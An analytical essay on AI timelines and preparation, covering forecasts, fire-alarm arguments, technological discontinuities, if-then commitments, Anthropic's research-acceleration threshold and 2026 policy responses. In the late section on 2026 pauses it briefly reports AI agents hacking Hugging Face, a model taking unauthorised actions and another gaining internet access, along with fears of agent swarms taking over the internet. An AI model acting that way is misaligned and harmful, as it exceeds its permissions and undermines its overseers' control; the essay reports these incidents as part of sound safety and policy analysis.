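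Kokotajlo's forecast also depends on what automated researchers would achieve. He accepts that current AI has serious limitations, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something. He expects these to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is automated and accelerating, leaving AI that can learn from all kinds of experience. If some of these limitations can only be overcome with years of real-world data or many more chips, full automation of AI research would not lead so quickly to full automation of everything else.

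The next table shows how much the feedback loop matters, assuming the current pace is twice the old one. It gives the remaining distance to a milestone in years of progress at the old pace.

| Progress still needed, at the old pace | Wait if the pace stays at double | Wait if the pace also doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 26 years | 13 years | 3.3 years |

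Someone who thinks that 26 years of progress remain, and that the pace will stay at double, should expect the milestone around 2040. If the same person thought the pace would double every year, the date would move to 2030. Neither man made these calculations, but they illustrate how two people can agree about the current pace and how much progress remains, yet still differ by a decade.

METR's finding of a single doubling in pace at Anthropic is compatible with both views. A pace well above double in 2027, without faster growth in computing power, would favour Kokotajlo's. If the pace stayed near double while Anthropic's AI kept improving, that would suggest that harder problems or limits on experiments were offsetting the extra labour, as Erdil would expect.

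Their predictions already differ widely for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots doing simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

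## Should preparation wait for clearer signs?

By the time it is clear whether Kokotajlo or Erdil was right, it may be too late to act on the answer. Long before AI progress sped up, some researchers thought that work on the dangers of AI should wait until the technology was visibly close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known reply in 2017, in the essay that compares signs of AGI to smoke and fire alarms.

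### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10%. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same.

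A fire alarm gets people out of a building even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. If people ignored smoke because they thought a fire unlikely, they would have even more reason to ignore an alarm. He concludes that people who see smoke stay put because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that an alarm removes that fear.

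Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would do the same for AI, because people could dispute every earlier sign. Each success is evidence both that AI has improved and that the task was easier than it looked, and a critic can always stress the second explanation. He thought AlphaGo's methods were fairly general and took its victory more seriously than Deep Blue's. But he said we would have to watch the same thing happen on a thousand Earths to know how many years' notice a victory at Go gives.

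Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to recognise when transformative AI was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men led their fields, so people who knew less had even less chance of seeing what was coming. Yudkowsky thinks experts tend to judge how far away an advance is by how hard their work feels, and it always feels hard because leading researchers are paid to work on difficult problems. Meanwhile, their tools improve. He estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

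He also doubted that confident statements about distant dates came from any real model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly, one with unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and the other with scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%.

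His other evidence was the 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a date 44 years away, while those asked when all occupations could be automated gave one 121 years away. A reader of the essay suggested, as a partial explanation, that the second group had first estimated dates for several increasingly difficult occupations and may have wanted each answer to be later than the one before. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on the question's wording give little reason to delay preparation.

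The examples of Wright and Fermi are less persuasive than they look, because Yudkowsky chose them for having been surprised by how soon their inventions came. As he admits, people also said flight was decades away when it really was. These mistakes show that an expert's confidence in a distant date is weak evidence, but they don't show that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky's argument for acting does not require transformative AI to be near. He borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Someone might still decide to leave most of the work for later, but they ought to have a schedule of what to do and when. Yudkowsky thinks people who put off work on AI safety rarely have one. He had noticed something similar among donors to his institute, since those who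 planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He adds that institutions that do nothing about a thirty-year warning are unlikely to respond well to an ambiguous five-year one.

He suggests a way for people to check their own reasons for waiting. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, can imagine that everyone else gives the same 50% and agrees on what should be done. If acting would then feel much easier, they were hesitating for some reason other than uncertainty about the date.

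Nine years later, parts of Yudkowsky's argument have held up better than others. He imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still point out that no AI wrote computer science papers or could hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both. He also expected people to be embarrassed to call AGI imminent until almost the last moment, but many researchers and company heads now say publicly that it could be a few years away. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial fire alarm because a significant increase in AI safety work followed it. A real fire alarm also makes clear what everyone should do, and people still don't agree on how to respond to AI progress.

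### Do people need an alarm?

Someone can expect AI later than Yudkowsky does and still accept most of his conclusion. Sarah Constantin, a writer who thought AI was probably further away, replied to him in the comments that she didn't really disagree that there would be no fire alarm, and that she thought useful safety research was already under way. She objected to being told that one "ought to feel" urgency. She also accepted that a secret project could be further ahead than anything in print, but thought Yudkowsky was not being probabilistic enough, since the absence of visible evidence is weak evidence against such a project.

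Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged the comparison with fire alarms, pointing out that real ones often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and participants sitting with actors still stayed in their seats. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left quickly when a person in a high-visibility vest did. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish or pay for their meals.

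Grace thinks alarms mostly work in simpler ways. They wake people who are asleep, they are too loud to sit through, and in schools and offices someone with authority has already decided that everyone must leave. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. Similarly, it is easier to say "have you seen what this model can do?" than "AI frightens me". None of these effects requires everyone to become convinced at once.

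She also argues that societies have often acted on dangers without such a moment. A few people worried about certain industrial chemicals and investigated them before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence, in 1976, that the chemicals were destroying ozone. Several countries banned some uses of them. Similarly, a few biologists became uneasy about recombinant DNA experiments, and concern grew until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss it, although some colleagues objected throughout. In Grace's account, people trade impressions, and when a few risk looking silly, others find it easier to join them. Someone who has so far judged that AI doesn't need their attention should keep watching the evidence and correct for a bias towards calm, but shouldn't rush to act merely because there will never be an alarm.

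Grace isn't certain that the bias exists. People in a group have more information than a person alone, and since the smoke was harmless, the groups were right to stay. Students who did nothing told the experimenters they had taken the smoke for steam or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment, people who heard a stranger having a seizure were less likely to help if they believed others could hear it too. Embarrassment doesn't explain this well, since those others couldn't see what they did. Her best guess is that people are reluctant to stand out in any way, which makes them somewhat too calm about many risks.

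A reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that she had mostly shown that alarms are rare, which Yudkowsky would accept. The reader thought their rarity was the problem, because people have to pay to build a system that warns everyone at once, and for most dangers nobody has done so.

Grace is persuasive about how concern usually spreads, and public attitudes to AI since 2021 fit her account better than they fit Yudkowsky's picture of people sitting still in the smoke. But concern that grows gradually protects people only if the danger grows no faster. People could argue about ozone depletion for years because the damage was also slow.

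### When the last sign comes too late

Suppose an ability doubles every four months, and everyone agrees to start preparing when AI reaches a tenth of the dangerous level. The remaining tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, which is enough time for preparations that take nine months. But if a single new model advances by three doublings soon after AI reaches that point, less than six weeks remain, and the same preparations won't be finished in time. Preparations that take two years would be too late even without the jump.

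The possibility of a discontinuity therefore strengthens the case for early preparation without bringing the expected date closer. To judge how likely a discontinuity is, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years sooner a technology reached a given level than it would have at the earlier rate of progress. For example, if a quantity has been growing by two units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

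| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years of progress | 20 |
| At least 100 years of progress | 15 |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 |

Ten events caused all the jumps in the last row, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sent a short message in hours when the fastest ships took over a week. The list also includes an Egyptian pyramid, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, and a superconductor that worked at unexpectedly high temperatures.

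On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or roughly 1% per decade. But because the jumps were large, they accounted for 14% of all the progress in the study. The 14% figure may be more relevant to AI, because if transformative AI requires some level of ability, and that level could be anywhere on the scale, the chance that a jump carries AI past it is closer to 14% than 1%.

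These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that closer study would confirm about four of these, and thought even that might be too many. Four out of 50 is 8%, a quarter of the share AI Impacts found.

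The study included two trends in AI, and neither jumped as much as ten years ahead. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, whose success at recognising images in 2012 drew many researchers to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. AI Impacts also reviewed arguments that AGI is more likely than other technologies to arrive in a jump, and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

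However, we can't learn from the study how common smaller jumps are. The jump that ruined the preparations in the example was three doublings at four months each, or only one year of progress, so the study would not have counted it as a discontinuity. AI is now changing so fast that a jump of one year may be enough to catch people unprepared, while a slowly changing technology would have to jump ahead by decades.

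Some jumps were also more predictable than they looked. Until 1919 ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liners in 1909, but it could not fly far enough. Aeroplanes then got steadily faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record. When they could finally fly the distance, the record speed rose about fourfold. Grace thinks that someone watching the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that intercontinental missiles caused in 1957.

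Automated AI research could have a threshold of this kind. If AI does 95% of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the job goes 20 times as fast. Once AI can do the last 5%, that limit disappears. This might look like a sudden jump to a forecaster who watched only the speed of research, but tracking the share of the work that still needed people would give some warning.

Grace found that jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well the product did its main job. By the same reasoning, we should expect more jumps in scores on individual AI benchmarks than in how useful AI is overall.

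### How likely does it have to be?

People can often decide whether to prepare without agreeing on a probability. Suppose that preparing now costs 1, in whatever unit we like, and averts a loss of 50 if transformative AI arrives before late preparation could finish. If the probability of such an early arrival is p, preparing is worthwhile when

p × 50 > 1

so it pays whenever p is above 2%. In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would avert. Two people who put p at 10% and 30% disagree a good deal about AI, but both should prepare. If the same preparation would avert a loss of only 5, the threshold rises to 20%, and their disagreement decides the matter.

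| Loss averted | Threshold | Net benefit if p is 10% | Net benefit if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | +4 | +14 |
| 5 | 20% | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The date therefore matters, and better forecasts are worth paying for, when the threshold falls inside the disputed range. In the second case, someone who thinks 10% and 30% are equally likely to be the right figure has an expected benefit of zero from preparing. If a study could establish the right figure in time, they would prepare only if it was 30%, which gives an expected benefit of half of 0.5, or 0.25. They should be willing to pay up to that much for the study. In the first case they should pay nothing, because they would prepare whatever the study found.

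If late preparation would fail only if transformative AI arrived in a jump, AI Impacts' figure of 14%, drawn from the history of technology, can serve as a rough value for p. It is above the 2% threshold and below the 20% one. Even if the figure is four times too high because the trends studied were chosen as likely to contain jumps, the corrected figure of 3.5% is still above 2%. The base rate is therefore good enough to justify cheap and effective preparation, though it is much too uncertain to use to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

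Anyone can use this arithmetic to justify almost any measure by assuming a large enough loss, and estimates of the harm from advanced AI go as high as human extinction. But the 50 in the example is the loss that preparation would be expected to avert. If a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and preparation has a 5% chance of preventing it, the figure is 50. With a 0.5% chance, it falls to 5. A critic can accept that the danger is enormous and still object that nobody knows how to reduce it. The cost of preparation should also include whatever else the same people and money could have achieved, which for a talented researcher may be a lot.

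### The case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued for delaying some of this work. He compared people to someone who is nearsighted, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. A researcher might spend ten years on one way of making AI safe and then find that AI takes another form, that some other problem mattered more, or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

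In the decision example, if preparing early means a nine in ten chance of preparing for the wrong thing, the expected loss averted falls by a factor of ten, from 50 to 5. The threshold for preparing then rises from 2% to 20%, so someone who puts the chance of an early arrival at 10% is right to wait.

Developments since 2017 give Ord's worry some support. When Yudkowsky wrote that year, safety researchers were studying, among other problems, how to make a learning system pursue a goal defined in terms of the outside world rather than simply chase its own reward signal. The transformer appeared the same year, and language models later became the leading systems. Some of the older work may still apply, because developers now train language models with rewards too, but nobody in 2017 could have known which parts would.

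Ord thought some kinds of work were more valuable the earlier they were done. Someone heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, and skills or political influence gained early can be used for longer. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start, though he was least sure of this point. Money, influence and trained people also remain useful if the danger turns out to be different from what people expected.

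His advice also depended on the date. In 2014 he assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His median estimate for transformative AI is now 2038, twelve years away, and researchers can study systems that may be direct predecessors of the dangerous ones. By his own reasoning, specific work is now much more valuable.

Governments face a similar problem when they write rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers by Bengio and more than a hundred other experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report sets out the evidence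 on the risks but, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes, makes no specific policy recommendations.

Early rules can entrench mistakes. A law might, for example, keep companies running a particular safety test long after every model could pass it. The requirement would be hard to remove, because companies would have built departments around the test and regulators would have to explain why they were dropping a safety rule. But this is a stronger argument against rigid rules than against early ones. Legislators can write a law that expires unless they renew it, or let a regulator replace the test. Preparation that consists of learning, such as studying how current systems fail, carries little of this risk.

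Warning too early can also make people less willing to listen later. In April 2022, after a week of striking research papers, one writer urged leaders of the effective altruism movement, which had funded much of the work on AI risk, to raise the alarm. The writer saw a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and argued that there was no risk of crying wolf. Readers objected that the post contained no plan. One worried that the community would "spend our chips" and achieve nothing, and another that governments would respond with hasty, badly designed bans. The writer soon withdrew the call but kept the forecast, which does not look foolish today. Even a warning that is reasonable about the danger can fail if it doesn't ask for specific action.

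Naming a year is risky because people may dismiss the whole idea of transformative AI if that year passes quietly. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord expects this reaction to the *AI 2027* scenario, which many news outlets reported as a firm prediction. Ord would prefer that people who warn about AI give a range of dates, which is harder to turn into a headline but won't be proved wrong on a particular day.

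### Plans that suit more than one date

Ord thinks there is a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive within about three years and a 10% chance that it will take more than a hundred. He gives such a wide range because well-informed people still disagree and many of them are very unsure themselves.

Ord warns policymakers against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't reasonably carry on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks it will probably last until the events are upon us, when only "knee-jerk" responses will still be possible. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he again called it a common mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

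Planning for a wide range of arrival dates also means continuing slow projects. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about these risks, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. If it was several times better than his next best option, it still is. The same reasoning applies to training students or founding a research field. He thinks that governments and most academics do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for a late one.

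In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They object to policies that make sense only if superintelligence is close, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies. They think this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if those companies failed. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to limit and recover from harm of any kind. Their proposals include better reporting of AI incidents and more technical expertise in government.

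Resilience relies on people learning from failures and repairing the damage, so it offers little protection against a failure that nobody survives or that permanently takes control away from people. Yudkowsky would stress this limit. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a failure is unlikely enough that preventing it should not dictate policy, but someone who gives it even a few per cent chance will want prevention as well.

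But one can want prevention as well without rejecting resilience. A government that expects gradual change needs officials who understand AI, and one that expects a sudden jump needs them even more, because it will have no time to train them. Incident reports would help regulators deal with ordinary faults and might also reveal the first signs of something worse. Better security for hospitals and power grids would help against today's criminals even if AI became no more capable. Such benefits, which don't depend on transformative AI, offset the cost of these measures, so in the decision example their net cost is close to zero, and so is the threshold. The measures that take longest should start first, since a ministry can issue an emergency order in a day but needs much longer to develop experienced inspectors.

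Even some stricter rules can be justified without expecting transformative AI soon. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July, says Ord thinks that AI that improves itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than ten years away. Yet Ord would immediately ban models if people can't monitor their chain of thought, the working they produce before answering. Such a ban would probably disrupt companies least now, before they have built products around reasoning that nobody can follow.

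Forecasts matter most for the most expensive measures. Suppose that a long halt to the training of more capable models would cost 10 and avert a loss of 50, so that the threshold is 20%. If other preparations could not be ready before 2029, the halt should be judged by the probability of an intelligence explosion before then. Kokotajlo puts that probability above 50% and should favour the halt. Erdil puts it at 10% to 20% and should oppose the halt or be undecided. If a measure cost only 1 and averted the same loss, the threshold would be 2%, and both forecasts would be far above it. The most expensive measures are also the ones that people are most tempted to postpone until some agreed sign appears.

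## Can the signs that call for action be agreed in advance?

People who want to postpone an expensive measure can at least say what would make them take it. A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that commits someone to a stated action. For example, a company might promise not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until its safeguards reliably block such help. Setting a trigger is a middle position between acting now and waiting to see. It also answers Aaronson's complaint about people who keep changing the test, since everyone can read the test before any AI system passes it.

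### If-then commitments

Several people and organisations developed the idea of if-then commitments at about the same time. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits METR, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government. The main text is Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place. Karnofsky argued that people can adopt these commitments without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent, as long as they agree that certain situations would call for certain protections. A commitment can give real protection to someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 while requiring little of someone who expects it in 2060.

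The saving can be large. In the earlier example, a halt to training costs 10 and averts a loss of 50. For someone who puts the chance of the danger at 10%, halting now costs 10 and is expected to save only 5. If a trigger starts the halt only when the danger is coming, the expected cost falls to 1, and even this person should agree to it. But if the trigger goes off half the time, the expected cost rises to 5 and cancels the benefit, and if it goes off too late, the halt averts none of the loss.

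By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by a summit in France in 2025. That month, Karnofsky proposed six capabilities that might warrant such commitments in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

The frameworks of 2026 still work roughly this way. Developers test new models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and a model that reaches a stated level, called a capability threshold, requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI checks whether its models reach levels it calls High and Critical, as *AI and Biological Risk* explains. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes risk reports on how its models compare with them.

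A company can change thresholds that it wrote itself. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", that Anthropic's definitions have gone from simple statements to more specific ones. More detail makes it harder to reinterpret a threshold after a model has reached it, but anyone who relied on the old wording has to work out whether the new version is stricter or looser.

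### What a good trigger needs

A trigger is useful only if someone can measure it before the danger arrives, and models keep outgrowing the tests. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model did too well for the tasks to set any upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely on past trends and some information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's models had also outgrown the company's own best task-based tests of automated research, according to a blog post on its risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

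The measurement should also be hard to skew. A developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and loses money if a trigger is met, so small choices can favour the company even if nobody cheats. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of later evidence, including its own tests.

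METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A trigger set at full automation would not cover that danger.

Outsiders also need to see the result, or the company can decide alone whether the condition holds. When METR (2026) assessed the later Mythos 5.1, it had access to the model for ten business days. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Even an honest summary arrives late if the company has already been using the model internally. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out that METR later found it very useful to know when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, a date the public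 doesn't see.

### How fast progress uses up the margin

A trigger also has to go off early enough for people to finish responding. Suppose some ability doubles every d months, and a company sets its trigger at a quarter of the level it considers dangerous. Two doublings then separate the trigger from the danger. If it takes m months to establish that a model has reached the trigger and r months to respond, then

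months to spare = 2d − m − r

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report gives an idea of m. The review assessed the company's models as of 15 July and came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. Suppose the response is to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by a foreign government, and that this takes six months.

| Doubling time | Trigger to danger | Left after measuring | To spare after responding | Highest trigger that leaves enough time |
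|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 10 months | 4 months | 37% of the dangerous level |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | −2 months | 18% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 0 months | −6 months | 3% |

The first two rows correspond roughly to the growth of METR's time horizons since 2019 and since 2024. A plan that would finish four months early at the older pace would finish two months late at the newer one, even if the trigger and the speed of the work stayed the same.

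If testing took two weeks, as it did for Mythos 5.1, the plan in the second row would have six weeks to spare. But METR called that assessment preliminary, and a quick test is more likely to be wrong. Alternatively, doing half of the security work in advance would leave a month to spare.

The company could instead set the trigger lower, but it would get more false alarms. At 3% of the dangerous level, the danger is still five doublings away, and progress might stop before then. Few companies would halt training at that point, though they might well start hiring security staff. So it makes sense to set early triggers for cheap responses and later ones for expensive responses. The trigger also needs to allow for error in the estimate of the dangerous level, because if the true level is half the estimate, the company gets one fewer doubling of warning.

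Christiano now doubts that companies could respond in time. In an interview that Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. He also worries that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety, someone might steal the model or the methods behind it. If he is right, withholding the most dangerous models is not enough, and companies need good security in place before the trigger is reached.

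*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would apply if-then commitments to whole countries. One reader put the objection more bluntly: "So race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". Whether that is fair depends on how much warning the trigger gives. A trigger two years before the danger is hardly at the brink, but in the table's last row a company would learn that it had reached the trigger only when the danger had arrived.

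### Anthropic's early warning threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how people can disagree about a trigger even when it contains a number. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, Anthropic has to observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate they reached before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to the research caused the acceleration, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

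In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. METR also read a less definite private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

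In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true, because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, while the risk is still low. The disagreement is over whether the models had crossed it, and the threshold's wording allows either answer.

One reason is that the result was so close to the threshold. If the old rate was 10% higher than the company assumed, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.79, and if it was 10% lower, the ratio rises to 2.19. The comparison also depends on which earlier period counts as the fastest sustained one. And a company can expect an acceleration it has not yet observed, so two people with the same data can disagree about whether the first condition holds.

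The burden of proof matters even more, because it can greatly change the speed at which the same threshold requires action. METR's later estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose future estimates are uncertain in the same proportion. If Anthropic has to act only once the whole interval is above 2, the estimate must reach about 2.5. If it has to act unless the whole interval is below 2, an estimate of about 1.4 is enough. A written rule for doubtful cases would remove much of this ambiguity, and it would be easier to agree on before anyone knows the result.

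By the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed the threshold, it was also already arguing about later models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment. In the week of the assessment, the company told investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

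The threshold was still useful because it gave METR a specific claim to check, and Anthropic could not reply that a doubling had never been the test. But METR could not publish most of its best evidence, and a trigger that only the company and its invited reviewers can check depends a good deal on the company's goodwill.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that governments should have this power, but thinks that contested decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Some researchers would rather not rely on judgements about capability. The AI Futures Project puts more hope in limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors would still have to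 measure it, but they would not have to decide how dangerous a model was.

### Did the signs of 2026 change behaviour?

Companies did stop some training in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In the summer, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

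These were responses to incidents. They show that companies will interrupt their work when a system escapes its limits, but the companies did so largely to repair the controls, and then resumed training. None of them shows that a company would stop because a model had become too capable.

Amodei's call for a slowdown in September had both kinds of cause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the speed of AI progress since about the summer as the first of two reasons, and it also draws on the Hugging Face hack. Downes (2026) notes in a commentary on the essay that Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The hack was limited, but it looked much more serious to someone who expected the next agents to be far more capable.

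On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore closer to a response to capability than the earlier pauses were. But news reports of the essay do not connect the delay to the threshold for automated research, so it is weak evidence that the threshold worked.

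*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff and their AI systems can keep finding better methods to use in the next model when training starts.

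The estimate measures only how much later the danger arrives, and a delay can achieve more than that. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. Six weeks of work by 100 people is about eleven and a half years of work by one. The delay could be worth far more than three days if they fix a serious weakness, but otherwise the company will face the same danger at almost the same time.

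In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed an if-then commitment. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, its developer must wait before using it to improve future models. He suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. The AI Futures Project estimates that 14-day waits throughout the automation of AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would cause delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Deciding whether a model is a significant advance is easier than deciding whether it is dangerous, and the rule requires only the first judgement. A company could still avoid the wait by releasing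 many small improvements, unless each of them counted.

### Bills and warnings

Governments have moved more slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He had earlier favoured passing transparency laws first and using what they revealed to support stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which left little time for two rounds of legislation.

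American legislation has largely stalled, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December, describes three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Officials could therefore act on a model's capabilities before it had harmed anyone. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and time horizons will grow about 23-fold in that time if they double every four months.

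Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an outright ban on superintelligent AI, which would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits. This would write into law both the warning signs and the response to them. The proposal has not passed.

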